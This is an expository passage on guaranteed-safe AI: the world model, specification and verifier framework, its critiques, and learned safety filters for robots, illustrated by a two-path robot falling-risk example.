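Dalrymple and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to have a quantitative safety guarantee, based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must show that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. Ideally the verifier produces a formal proof covering every possible input, but a bound on the probability of failure can also count.

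For the two-path robot, the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of falling per crossing. With a correct model, the verifier rejects the edge path, where the risk is 18.5%, and accepts the inner path.

Critics object that such a proof holds only for the model. If the robot has taken 20 edge steps without a fall and the risk in its model is zero, the verifier can correctly prove that the edge path meets the specification, even though the robot will fall on almost one crossing in five.

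The proposal defines the guarantee relative to the model and addresses the objection by setting requirements for that model. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the possible harm. It doesn't have to describe the whole world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. In the edge path example, 20 safe steps are consistent with a risk of up to about 14% per step. A cautious model would use that upper limit, so the verifier would reject the path.

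This reply works if the designers can show that the model is cautious enough. To show this, they need evidence from the real environment, such as the about 1,200 safe edge steps needed to support a 1% limit per crossing.

The earlier paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) responds to a different doubt, that people could never prove anything about a very complex AI system. It suggests having a powerful AI find the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People would then need to understand only the specification and a checking program, which can be as short as a few hundred lines. The paper also argues that work can begin with properties that are easy to specify, before anyone has formally defined harm to people. These arguments support the verifier and the specification, but they don't show that the world model is right.

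Some later work addresses the gap between the model and reality. According to Mootz and colleagues, a 2025 theorem by Lutkus and colleagues shows that a safety proof in a latent space carries over to the real system if it leaves a buffer proportional to the largest error in the model's latent predictions. Mootz and colleagues add a second buffer, because a safe state and a dangerous one can share the same latent state. Calculating either buffer requires the true state of the environment, which a robot with only a camera doesn't know.

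The filters tested on real robots use simpler versions of the same three components: a learned world model, a classifier trained on labelled failures as the specification, and an estimated safety value in place of a proof. Their statistical guarantees apply to individual parts, such as the threshold for unfamiliar steps. Nakamura, Seo, Cao and their colleagues all acknowledge that their complete filters have no formal guarantee, because errors in the model, the classifier and the safety value can combine.
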